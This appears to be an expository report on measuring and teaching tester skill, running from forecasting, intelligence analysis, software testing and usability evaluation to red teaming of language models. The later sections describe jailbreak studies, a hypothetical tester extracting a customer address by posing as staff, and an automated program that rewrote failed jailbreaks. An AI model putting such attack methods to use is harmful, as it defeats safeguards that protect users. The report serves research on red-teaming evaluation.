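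Researchers only partly know why some forecasters are more accurate than others. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. But in the project's analysis of all four years, training, forecasts per question, cognitive ability and motivation together explained only 10% to 20% of the variance in accuracy.

Forecasters' confidence also roughly matched their accuracy over three years, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. Regular scores probably helped. But when forecasters declared an outcome certain early in the life of a question, they were right only about 70% of the time.

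### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have mostly tried to improve analysis with structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures for setting out one's reasoning. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* offers them as a remedy for incomplete and ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind. The most widely used technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), according to *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025).

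Heuer, who developed ACH at the CIA, wanted to correct a common habit. Analysts tend to pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they have enough. They may not notice that the same evidence would fit other answers equally well. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer sets out eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see things differently.
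2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including any expected evidence that is missing.
3. Draw a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
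6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer's example is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein that Iraq would not retaliate doesn't help answer this, because he might say so whatever he planned. Heuer compares this kind of evidence to a fever, which tells a doctor that a patient is ill but not with which illness. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be useful evidence, because they are more likely if Iraq is preparing an attack.

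Heuer also warns analysts not to dismiss deception just because they see no sign of it. A competent deceiver leaves few signs, so analysts should keep deception on their list of hypotheses at least until a systematic search has failed to support it.

### Tests on working analysts

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half of them, chosen at random, first took a half-day course in ACH. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They received each tribe's share of the population and 12 pieces of evidence about the man, such as his language, with the probability that a member of each tribe would match each piece.

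The right answer follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The last column below is the third column divided by the second, and it shows how strongly the evidence alone favours each tribe.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after the evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.60 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.53 |
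| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.69 |

The man most likely belonged to the Conda, but an analyst who weighed the evidence perfectly and ignored the population shares would judge the Acanda about as likely. ACH has no step for taking those shares into account.

| What analysts did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Considered which evidence could tell the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
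| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The course changed how analysts worked but not how often they were right. Neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. However, the study was so small that it could have missed even a benefit of 20 percentage points.

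Most of the ACH group did not follow the method either. Only five of the 25 based their choice solely on evidence against each tribe, as Heuer recommends, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues point out that adding up both sides makes fuller use of the information. They also note that the guidance in a British defence intelligence manual is to add up how well the evidence fits each hypothesis, so the written method had changed too. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after a short course, and is weaker evidence of what would happen if they followed every step.

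One could object that the task left little room for ACH to help, because Heuer thought people were bad at coming up with hypotheses and the researchers supplied all four. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are messier, and they see no reason why a method that fails on a simple task should work on a harder one. That is plausible for weighing evidence, but the experiment could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of hypotheses they would otherwise have missed.

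Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018, *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*) also found no benefit, but they studied the same analysts, so this is not independent confirmation. They then corrected the analysts' probabilities statistically and averaged them across people, which cut the error by 61%. The Good Judgment Project had also improved its forecasts by using an algorithm to combine them, giving some forecasters more weight. An organisation can evidently improve its judgments without making its analysts more skilled.

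Other experiments have been mostly discouraging. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports that ACH users gave weight to evidence that did not distinguish between the hypotheses, a mistake the table is meant to prevent. An experiment on the version that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches found no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes), but it could have missed a moderate effect. An earlier experiment with 24 people, described by Dhami and colleagues, found less confirmation bias among ACH users, but only among those without experience as analysts. The experienced analysts had shown less bias to begin with.

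In a 2000 paper, Robert Folker of the US Air Force compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with less formal approaches and found that ACH had a significant advantage (cited in Federation of American Scientists, 2006).

Advocates of ACH often defend it on grounds other than accuracy. Heuer valued the table as a record of how an analyst had reached a conclusion, and argued that it helps colleagues discuss their differences without making them personal. According to Niemoczynski, Pherson holds that analysis should be judged by how useful the product is, whatever logic the analyst used. These are reasonable aims, but the record is of limited use if the conclusion doesn't follow from it, as happened with nine of the 25 analysts in the British test.

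RAND, a research organisation, observed that US intelligence agencies were strongly promoting structured techniques but had made little effort to find out whether these improved analysis.

### Military red teams and devil's advocates

Another way to counter an analyst's blind spots is to assign someone else to disagree. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, CIA director William Colby proposed making this an official part of US intelligence work. According to *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, the proposal did not lead to a dedicated unit or a rule about when analysts had to invite a challenge. Lessons from the proposal did influence later efforts, including the Red Cell, a CIA unit created after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

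The US Army opened a school for red teamers in 2005. According to the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook*, the school taught people to challenge an organisation's plans and assumptions, which has little to do with breaking into anything. The school's director calls this kind of red teaming "a form of risk management for the human brain."

The courses were based on four principles. Students examined their own beliefs and habits, partly through a daily journal. They learned how groups suppress disagreement, for example when a junior officer knows of a problem but doesn't dare contradict a superior. They studied why people in other cultures might value different things and act differently. They also practised taking arguments apart and looking for alternatives.

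The handbook also describes nearly fifty tools, including ACH, devil's advocacy and the premortem, in which a group imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. The school stressed repeated practice and told readers not to treat the handbook as a checklist. That advice is sensible, given how little checklists helped code reviewers, but it makes the teaching harder to evaluate. A fair test would be to plant flaws in a set of plans and compare how many flaws graduates found with how many were found by similar officers who had not attended the school.

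Critics of plans also have to persuade people, who may discount an objection from somebody whose job is to object. Ines, the red teamer at the online shop, mostly avoids this problem because she can show the engineers the address that the assistant gave her. She is more like a devil's advocate when she suspects a weakness she can't demonstrate, or when the engineers deny that what she found is a failure.

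### Scoring a tester who finds nothing

A forecaster gets a score even when the event in question doesn't happen. A 10% forecast then scores 0.02, and over many questions these scores show whether the forecaster's caution was justified. If Ines tests the assistant for two days and finds nothing, she gets no score.

She could borrow the forecasters' method. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that at least one of five other testers will extract a customer's address within the next month. If one does, she scores 1.62, and if none does, she scores 0.02. Dozens of such forecasts about different assistants would give her some of the feedback on her judgment of safety that her ordinary work doesn't provide.

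If only two assistants in a hundred had the weakness, somebody who tested nothing and always said 0% would average a score of 0.04, which looks excellent. Ines would have to score below 0.04 to show any skill. A harder problem is that the other testers might miss the same weakness she did, and she would then get a good score despite being wrong. An auditing game would avoid this, although people may be better at finding planted flaws than ones that arise in training.

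The training carries over more easily. A red teamer can learn in an hour to ask how often similar models have failed similar tests before judging a new model. Teams of testers can share what they notice, as the forecasters did, and managers can give more work to those who have done well.

It is less certain that a leading red teamer would stay ahead as the superforecasters did, because developers use red teamers' reports to harden the next model. The superforecasters faced new questions every year, but nobody studied their methods to make the next year's events harder to predict.

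## Software testers and usability evaluators

Researchers can measure the skill of software testers by choosing a program whose faults are already known, giving it to every tester, and counting how many faults each one finds. They don't have to wait for future events to check the answers, as they would with forecasters. Researchers have studied usability evaluators in a similar way. These evaluators look for features of a design that will confuse or slow down its users. Like red teamers, they can disagree about whether something they found is a problem.

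### Fifteen faults in a small program

In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978), 59 experienced professionals looked for faults in a program of only 63 statements. According to *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996), the participants were software developers on a course for IBM employees, and the program, which arranged text into lines, contained 15 faults. Sixteen people tested the program using only its specification, another 16 could also see the source code, and 27 read the code by hand in teams of three.

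On average the participants found a third of the faults. Burke's *the best ways to find bugs in your code* summarises a textbook account of what appears to be the same experiment, in which the average was five of the 15 faults and nobody found more than nine. The participants who tested by running the program had no time limit, and Myers had told them to continue until they believed they had found every failure, so most of them evidently stopped too early.

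The participants' success varied widely, but Myers could not explain why, since neither testing experience nor scores on a preliminary test correlated strongly with it. The three approaches were about equally effective, although reading the code took the most time. Pairs who tested the program independently and then pooled their findings got the best results for the effort. Everybody tested the same program, so the experiment could not show whether the best testers would also do best on another.

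### Provoking a failure and recognising it

A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that appears when an input triggers the fault. A tester therefore has to choose an input that causes a failure and then recognise that the output is wrong. Myers's participants had trouble with both. They mostly tried conventional inputs and overlooked many of the failures their own tests produced.

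In an earlier experiment, which Lott and Rombach also describe, Hetzel (1976) had 39 graduate students and professionals look for faults in three short programs and paid them up to $200 depending on their results. They noticed only about half of the failures that their tests triggered. The best participants did two to three times as well as the worst, and those who had taken more computer science courses tended to do better.

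The share of failures a tester reports is the share they provoke multiplied by the share of those they recognise. A tester who provokes 60% of the possible failures and recognises half of those will report 30%. If the same tester ran enough tests to provoke every failure once, they would still report only half of them.

In a later experiment, Basili and Selby (1987) gave three programs to 32 professional programmers with between 1.5 and 20 years of experience. The programmers again revealed and recorded only about half of the possible failures. Those who read the code did better than those who ran tests, whereas in Hetzel's experiment the readers had done worse. In all three experiments, the average participant missed about half or more of what there was to find.

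The same distinction applies to Ines. She can check a leaked address against the database, but if she were testing whether the assistant misleads customers about their right to a refund, she might provoke a wrong answer and not notice it. Programs that write thousands of attacks can help provoke failures, but a person or another program still has to judge the replies.

### Scripted and exploratory testing

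In scripted testing, testers write down each test's inputs, steps and expected output in advance. In exploratory testing, they design each test based on the result of the last one. Ines was doing exploratory testing when she noticed a remark about staff in a refusal and then posed as an employee. Supporters of exploratory testing argue that it makes better use of a tester's experience and creativity. If they are right, tests written in advance may be a poor substitute for a skilled tester.

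Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius compared scripted and unscripted testing in 2007 with 79 advanced software engineering students. Each student tested an open-source program for 90 minutes with scripts and for another 90 minutes without them. The program contained both natural and planted defects. The researchers found no significant difference in the number, type, difficulty or severity of the defects the students detected, but scripted testing produced more false reports.

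Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students and got much the same result. The two approaches were equally effective, but exploration took less effort because nobody had to prepare tests. The exploratory testers had trouble designing tests and recording what they had done, while the scripted testers struggled to decide how detailed their scripts should be. Itkonen and Mäntylä also acknowledge that scripts make testing easier to manage in a large organisation.

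By contrast, in four experiments published in 2015, with 24 practitioners and 46 students in total, exploratory testers found significantly more defects in 90 minutes than scripted testers did. Time pressure may explain this result. Itkonen and Mäntylä had suggested, from small differences between their own two experiments, that it harms scripted testing more. Testers who have to write a test before running it have less time left to observe failures. If so, scripts do not make testers worse at finding defects, but a short session may be too short for both writing and running the tests.

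DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency* finds serious problems with the 2007 experiment and criticizes the common habit of writing about exploratory testing as if it were a technique. This criticism affects how to read the averages, because exploring leaves most decisions to the tester. Its results should therefore depend heavily on who is doing it, and students may be a poor guide to what skilled explorers can achieve. A better test of the supporters' claim would compare strong and weak testers under both conditions, to see whether scripts narrow the gap between them.

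### What testers know when they spot a failure

Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2012), in *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing*, looked at what experience contributes. They filmed 12 testing sessions at four companies and asked the testers to think aloud while doing their usual work. The testers drew on three kinds of knowledge:

- **Knowledge of the domain**, meaning the users' world. A tester of an online shop might know that couriers do not deliver on a public holiday and so notice an impossible delivery date.
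- **Knowledge of the system.** The same tester might remember that a discount appeared two screens earlier and see that it has vanished from the bill.
- **General knowledge of software.** Somebody who knows that programs often mishandle accented letters might try a customer called Zoë.

According to Itkonen and colleagues, testers used this knowledge both to design tests that would provoke failures and to judge whether a result was correct. The testers also found many failures outside the area they had set out to test, which the researchers call windfall failures. Someone who only compares the output with a script's expected result could easily miss these, because the script covers only what its author thought to check.

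The study shows which knowledge testers drew on, but not how much difference it made. It had twelve sessions and no comparison group, so it can't show whether a newcomer given the same knowledge would find as many failures.

### Novices, specialists and double specialists

Usability research has come closer to measuring the value of such knowledge. Much of it concerns heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators check a design against a short list of accepted principles, such as giving users feedback and preventing errors. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) reports four experiments in which evaluators working alone found on average between 20% and 51% of the problems.

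*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) compared three groups that read the same printed dialogue between a customer and a bank's automated telephone system. The customer tries to move $1,000 from a savings account to a checking account. The customer enters the savings account's number, presses # as a shortcut for the checking account, enters the amount in cents, confirms the transfer, and only then hears "You do not have access to use this function."

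The novices were 31 computer science students with no usability training. The 19 regular specialists had a graduate degree or several years of work in the field, and the 14 "double specialists" also knew telephone systems. The table shows the share of each group that found each problem, for some of the 16 problems.

| Problem | Novices | Regular specialists | Double specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
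| Error message comes much too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer must enter the amount in cents | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Error message does not explain what to do | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| Customer must press # when it isn't needed | 3% | 32% | 71% |
| Menu gives each number before its meaning | 3% | 11% | 71% |
| Average for all 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |

Most novices noticed the worst problems, so training mattered less for these than for the subtler ones. Five problems account for about two-thirds of the double specialists' lead over the regular specialists, and all five involved using a telephone or hearing a dialogue instead of reading it. For example, a caller who hears "one for account information" has to remember the number before knowing whether it will be useful, whereas on a screen the order hardly matters. Nielsen concluded that the double specialists owed their lead to experience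 with this kind of system and weren't necessarily better at usability in general.

Experience predicted success in Nielsen's study, although it didn't in Myers's experiment or most code review studies. This is probably because Nielsen grouped people by what they had experience of, not by how long they had worked. His result fits what the hackers and testers told Votipka and colleagues about the value of having seen many kinds of flaw. But Nielsen didn't assign people to these groups at random, so specialists may also have been more motivated or more talented.

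The list of problems was also Nielsen's own, and he added six of the 16 after reading the evaluators' reports. A group could therefore do well partly because its members shared his view of what counted as a problem.

Evaluators seem to differ reliably in how many problems they find. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, report a correlation of 0.57 between the numbers of problems that the same people found in two case studies. This is good evidence that skill carries over from one design to another, though it leaves about two-thirds of the variance unexplained. The two tasks were also similar in kind, so this is near transfer.

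### Experts who see different problems

In heuristic evaluation, people may find different problems because they look at different parts of a design. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, removed much of this difference by giving four evaluators the same four videotapes of people using a system. Of the 93 problems the evaluators identified between them, only 20% were noticed by all four and 46% were noticed by just one. Every failure was already on the tapes, so the evaluators must have differed in what they recognised or in what they were willing to call a problem.

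Usability evaluators often find different problems in the same interface, which researchers call the evaluator effect. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports that Hertzum and Jacobsen found this effect with several evaluation methods, with agreement between evaluators ranging from 5% to 65%. A common way to calculate agreement is to divide the number of problems both evaluators found by the number at least one of them found. If two evaluators find ten problems each and have five in common, their agreement is 5/15, or 33%.

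Even experienced evaluators report different problems from the same test sessions. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, had nine experienced professionals analyse recordings of the same moderated sessions. On average, each reported 33% of all the problems the group reported. If no two had reported the same problem, the average would have been 11%.

These figures do not show who was right, because an evaluator who reports many problems that nobody else saw may be unusually perceptive or may be raising false alarms. The amount of agreement also depends on who decides whether two differently worded reports describe the same problem, and people disagree about that too. Red teams face both difficulties when they count the distinct weaknesses they have found in a model.

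Sauro, Atkins and colleagues write in *Is What You See What You Get?* that the evaluator effect, once controversial, is now well established and tends to grow when evaluators work with different methods, tasks or users. The usual remedy is to have several people work independently and combine their lists, as Myers's most successful pairs did.

### How many testers are enough

Nielsen and Landauer offer a formula for how much a group will find. Suppose a design has *N* problems and each evaluator has a chance *p* of finding any given one. As with repeated attempts at an attack, the chance that at least one of *n* independent evaluators finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the expected number of problems found is

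found(*n*) = *N*(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

When they fitted this curve to the results of 11 studies, *p* averaged 0.31. At that value, five evaluators would find 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, of the problems, which is the source of a popular rule that five evaluators are enough. But *p* ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 between studies, so the share found by five evaluators would range from 47% to 99%.

Problems also differ in difficulty. Suppose that each evaluator has a 60% chance of noticing any one of the easier half of a design's problems and a 2% chance for the harder half. The average is still 31%, but five evaluators will find 99% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, or 54% overall. Even 20 evaluators will find only 67%, whereas the formula gives more than 99%. The formula always overestimates in such cases, because additional evaluators mostly find the same easy problems again.

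Nielsen's data from the telephone bank show how large the error can be. The second column below gives the formula's result for each group's average, and the third gives what teams drawn from that group found.

| Team | Formula | Nielsen's data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 novices | 71% | 51% |
| 14 novices | 97% | Just over 75% |
| 5 regular specialists | 93% | 87% |
| 3 double specialists | 94% | 90% |

The formula is least accurate for the novices because their chances of finding a problem varied the most from one problem to another. Two-thirds of them noticed each of the two most obvious problems, but at least 90% of them missed each of ten others. Applying the formula to each problem separately, using the share of novices who found it, and averaging the results gives an estimate that five novices would find 49% of the problems. This is close to the 51% in Nielsen's data, so nearly all of the formula's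 error comes from treating the problems as equally hard.

Differences in skill within a team cause less trouble. Two independent evaluators with a 10% and a 52% chance of finding any given problem will together find 57% of the problems, while two who each have the average chance of 31% will find 52%. A manager who takes *p* from a study of specialists and then hires novices can still greatly overestimate how many problems the team will find. The formula also fails if everybody on the team tends to miss the same problems, because their misses are then no longer independent.

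The biggest difficulty is that in real work nobody knows *N*, the total number of problems. Nielsen and Landauer suggest estimating it from the overlap between evaluators. If two people find ten problems each and 15 different problems between them, then *p*, the chance that one evaluator finds a given problem, is 2 − 15/10 = 0.5, and *N* = 10/0.5 = 20, which leaves five still to find. They report that these estimates vary widely with only two or three evaluators but become stable with about six.

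A stable estimate can still be wrong. Using the novices' results at the telephone bank, the model estimated a total of 12 problems, although the 31 novices had found 15 between them and the specialists found one more. Problems that hardly anyone on the team can recognise add almost nothing to the overlap, so a team that lacks some kind of knowledge will tend to underestimate how much it has missed.

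MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* narrows the five-user rule. Five users will probably reveal about 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, provided they all perform the same set of tasks. The rule does not cover rarer problems or those that arise in other tasks. Red teamers look for such rare problems, and they have no fixed set of tasks because a chatbot's users can type anything. This may be one reason the number of successful attacks keeps rising in contests to break AI models.

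## Can the red teamer's skill be written down and taught?

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting screenshots of replies that the company had tried to prevent. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 of the most active posters, held in December 2022 and January 2023. Hardly any professional red teams for language models existed yet, so the interviews show how people learned the work before anyone could teach it.

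The 28 people included professors, a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist and a cannabis farm inventory worker. Their education ranged from high school to doctorates. Some attacked models for a living, but most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. They did not agree on a name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others called it alchemy or spellcasting.

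Inie and colleagues call the participants' outlook an "alchemist mindset". Participants mixed things together to see what would happen, often without knowing why something worked. One preferred the phrase "pile of powders and potions" to "toolbox", because people usually know what a tool does.

The researchers sorted the participants' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, in five families: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems. The details are now mainly of historical interest. Attacks stopped working from one week to the next during the interviews, and Inie and colleagues expected many entries to be out of date by publication. Techniques usually went out of date sooner than the strategies behind them, so a newcomer would probably have gained more from learning the strategies.

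One participant thought much of the work consisted of snap judgments about which techniques would succeed. Because people often can't describe such judgments, the researchers asked participants to share their screens and attack a model during the interview. Many participants thought they should keep an orderly record of what they had tried, but most didn't, so they had little to check their intuition against.

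Inie and colleagues did not measure how often participants succeeded. One participant struggled to recall an attack that had ultimately failed. If nearly every attack on the models of the time eventually worked, persistence may have mattered as much as judgment.

### The case that the skill is tacit

The best-known evidence that some skills are hard to teach in writing comes from physics. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build a new type of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The case suited a study of learning because everyone could see who had succeeded. The beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

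The journals contained good information about the laser, but nobody who relied only on written sources got one to work. Every successful builder had personal contact with someone who knew how to do it. In the 2021 interview, Collins went further and said builders had to have spent time in a laboratory with a working laser.

Builders who followed the circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which left a long wire between it and the top electrode. The laser would not work because the long wire had too much inductance, meaning it resisted rapid changes in current. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could copy it even if they didn't know what it was for.

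Collins concludes, much more broadly, that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to state. Even a student of algebra has to know that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in ink, but may stand for a different number in the next problem. Anyone who tried to write down all such rules would produce a list of every past use of *x*, which would be no guide to the next use. A list of past jailbreaks could likewise be no guide to new ones.

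The laser supports a more modest claim, that some tacit knowledge is only knowledge nobody has yet asked about in the right way. The missing knowledge fits into one sentence, "keep the wire short", and the builders had left it out because they did not know it mattered. Collins later studied a measurement on sapphire crystals that Russian physicists had made and others took many years to repeat. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) concluded that a small addition to what scientists put in their reports could help others repeat their experiments. The nurses who learned to describe the signs of infection in newborns are a similar case.

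Red teamers have two problems that the laser builders didn't. A lesson about one model may not hold for the next, whereas a short wire will always work better in that laser. Red teamers also can't always tell when they have succeeded. The physicists who built the gravitational-wave detectors Collins studied had the same problem, and disagreed about whether any of the detectors worked. A leaked address is as clear a sign of success as the smoking wall, but testers may disagree about whether a reply could mislead a customer. To recognise that kind of failure, a newcomer has to learn how other testers judge borderline cases, which may be harder to put in a manual than a technique.

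### Lists, datasets and toolkits

People have nevertheless written down a great deal. Besides their own list, Inie and colleagues mention a ranking of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, and garak, a program that runs attacks against a model in a structured way. They point out that such catalogues record the results of attacks but don't explain how or why people construct the attacks.

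Another, more practical weakness of taxonomies is that their categories can overlap, as *AutoPI* (2026) observes of two published lists of attack techniques. A tester who has tried something from every category may have tried much the same thing several times, and can't use the list to work out how much is left to try.

Prompt datasets are collections of inputs that people write or gather to provoke failures. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with these datasets. Twelve had made their own and ten had reused existing ones. All 22 had a background in computer science and 15 were PhD students, so the interviews mostly show how academic researchers codify red teaming.

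People who reused a dataset generally adopted its maker's idea of what counts as harm, and they also inherited its gaps. One participant found that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words, and another had the same complaint about a different dataset. Someone who practises on such a dataset will see many examples but few kinds of failure, and variety seemed to be what helped the hackers.

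Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single messages, although several participants thought longer conversations could bring out failures that one message would not. Ines got her address by adjusting each message to the last reply. A dataset of single messages would include her ninth attempt but not the other eight or her reasons for changing her approach. Collins compares most accounts of scientific work to a ship in a bottle with the glue already dry. The comparison also fits a prompt dataset, which anyone can use to test for attack transfer but which contains little of what the attacker knew.

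The participants also had trouble judging results. They were unsure whether to count it as a success when a model complied with a harmful request but gave no real help, for example by inventing instructions for making a bomb. One removed 100 copyright prompts from a widely used test because the labels did not match his understanding of the law. Many used language models as judges to save time, but one participant found that such a judge could give different scores to the same prompt.

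Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, wrote down the tester's assignment but let the tester choose how to attack. They used a program to generate instructions for 225 red teamers, who held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. Each set of instructions named a rule to make the model break, a level of aggression and a type of use to imitate, and some also named a demographic group to target. One of Inie and colleagues' participants had worked in a similar way, with a spreadsheet that paired lines of attack with groups of people.

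The instructions steered the testers. The most common themes in their conversations were gender stereotypes, racial bias and medicine, all of which the instructions had asked for. Weidinger and colleagues also believe the conversations were less clustered than those in two earlier collections, based on a visual comparison of maps that place similar conversations close together. Their counts give this little support, since the three largest of 20 themes made up 56% of the STAR conversations, compared with 52% and 43% in the earlier collections. The study also had no control group that attacked the same model without the generated instructions.

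### Do people get better when someone teaches them?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares how many failures newcomers find in AI models with and without red-team training. Courses and developers' guides for outside testers may well work, but, unlike the forecasters' probability training, they have no measured benefit.

The closest study, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), compared people who already differed in their knowledge of jailbreaking. Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to write a fake news story. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 out of 10 or lower, and the rest rated it higher. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples, and participants could try as many times as they liked.

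The self-rated experts tended to get more detailed replies and to succeed more often, while some of the novices never succeeded. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, which never worked. Only 11 of the 46 experts did so. Most of the experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew, which presumably saved them time.

The novices' attempts were more varied, however, and some novices invented a new kind of pretext that worked at least once for everyone who tried it. Yu and colleagues suggest that existing examples had influenced the novices less. If so, teaching people a list could make them faster at finding known kinds of weakness and less likely to discover new ones. But the experts may also have been keener or made more attempts, and everyone worked on the same forbidden request, so the study can't show what a course would do for a novice.

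Yu and colleagues also turned some of what they had learned into a program that used one language model to rewrite failed attempts in three general ways and a second to score the replies. It made 729 of the participants' 766 failed attempts work, or 95%. That is impressive for such a simple method, though the program could revise each attempt up to 100 times and was attacking an old model. It had the most trouble with short, simple requests that contained no pretext to build on.

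A study of teachers shows that untrained testers are likely to miss adversarial use. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) draws on more than 17,000 messages to educational chatbots, from the teachers who built them and from the people who later used them. The teachers had written rules against misuse but had not tried to break them. Their tests covered 91% of the kinds of desired use that came up later, but only 26% of the kinds of adversarial use, such as attempts to get the chatbot to do students' homework.

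The study recommends building the syllabus from failures that have happened, with one test conversation for each kind of misuse. This should help people who would not otherwise think of attacking their own chatbot. It might help less for people who already know to do so, as with the code reviewers' checklists.

### An experiment on instructions

Even testers who never take a course get instructions. In a 2024 survey, Michael Feffer and others argued that red teaming lacks structure, with no common standards for what testers should do or report. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed up in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* by reviewing 228 red teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated.

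The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. They ranged from one line to several hundred words, and from a request to make the model behave badly to a detailed list of harms in a single field. Some included complete sample attacks and others had none. The other dimensions included the testers' expertise, pay and time limit, which ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises looking for the same harm in the same system could have almost entirely different instructions, and some reports didn't describe the instructions. This supports the charge that red teaming lacks structure, at least in published work.

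To find out whether these differences matter, Feffer and colleagues ran an experiment in which language models did the attacking. It had five steps:

1. They took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red teamers.
2. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail. The least detailed version named only the area, the next named a part of it, and the most detailed named one specific harm. This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions.
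3. The same model wrote 100 attacks for each set, and an existing program refined them.
4. The researchers used the attacks on five models whose weights are public, for a total of 45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks. Technical failures left 20,812 usable results.
5. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

The attack success rates below are the shares of attacks that succeeded, averaged over all five targets.

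| Feature of the instructions | Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| | Part of that area | 16.1% |
| | One specific harm | 17.3% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
| Examples | None | 14.4% |
| | Included | 21.7% |
| Definitions of harm | None | 18.7% |
| | Included | 15.1% |

All four features were statistically significant, although the evidence for definitions was by far the weakest (p = 0.042). Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions let the attacker draw on its training and long ones give it enough material to work with, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. They think examples help by giving the attacker a pattern to imitate, whereas a formal definition might trigger a refusal.

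The effect of making instructions more specific depends heavily on the area of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. The success rate for physical harm fell most on GLM-5.2, the biggest of the five targets, from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with the two more specific versions.

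This doesn't necessarily mean broad instructions make for better red teaming. An attacker with a broad assignment can choose an easier target, while one assigned a particular poison has to get past whatever protection the developer has built around it. The success rate also counts minor and serious harms equally. Since each area had only one specific harm, the results may reflect which harm was chosen as much as how detailed the instructions were.

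The findings on length, examples and definitions are even less secure. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the area of harm and the level of detail, but the other features came with the five original sets of instructions. If one version of a set had examples, every version of it did, and the same was true of definitions. So although there were more than 20,000 attacks, these findings rest on comparing a few sets of instructions with a few others, and the sets could differ in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

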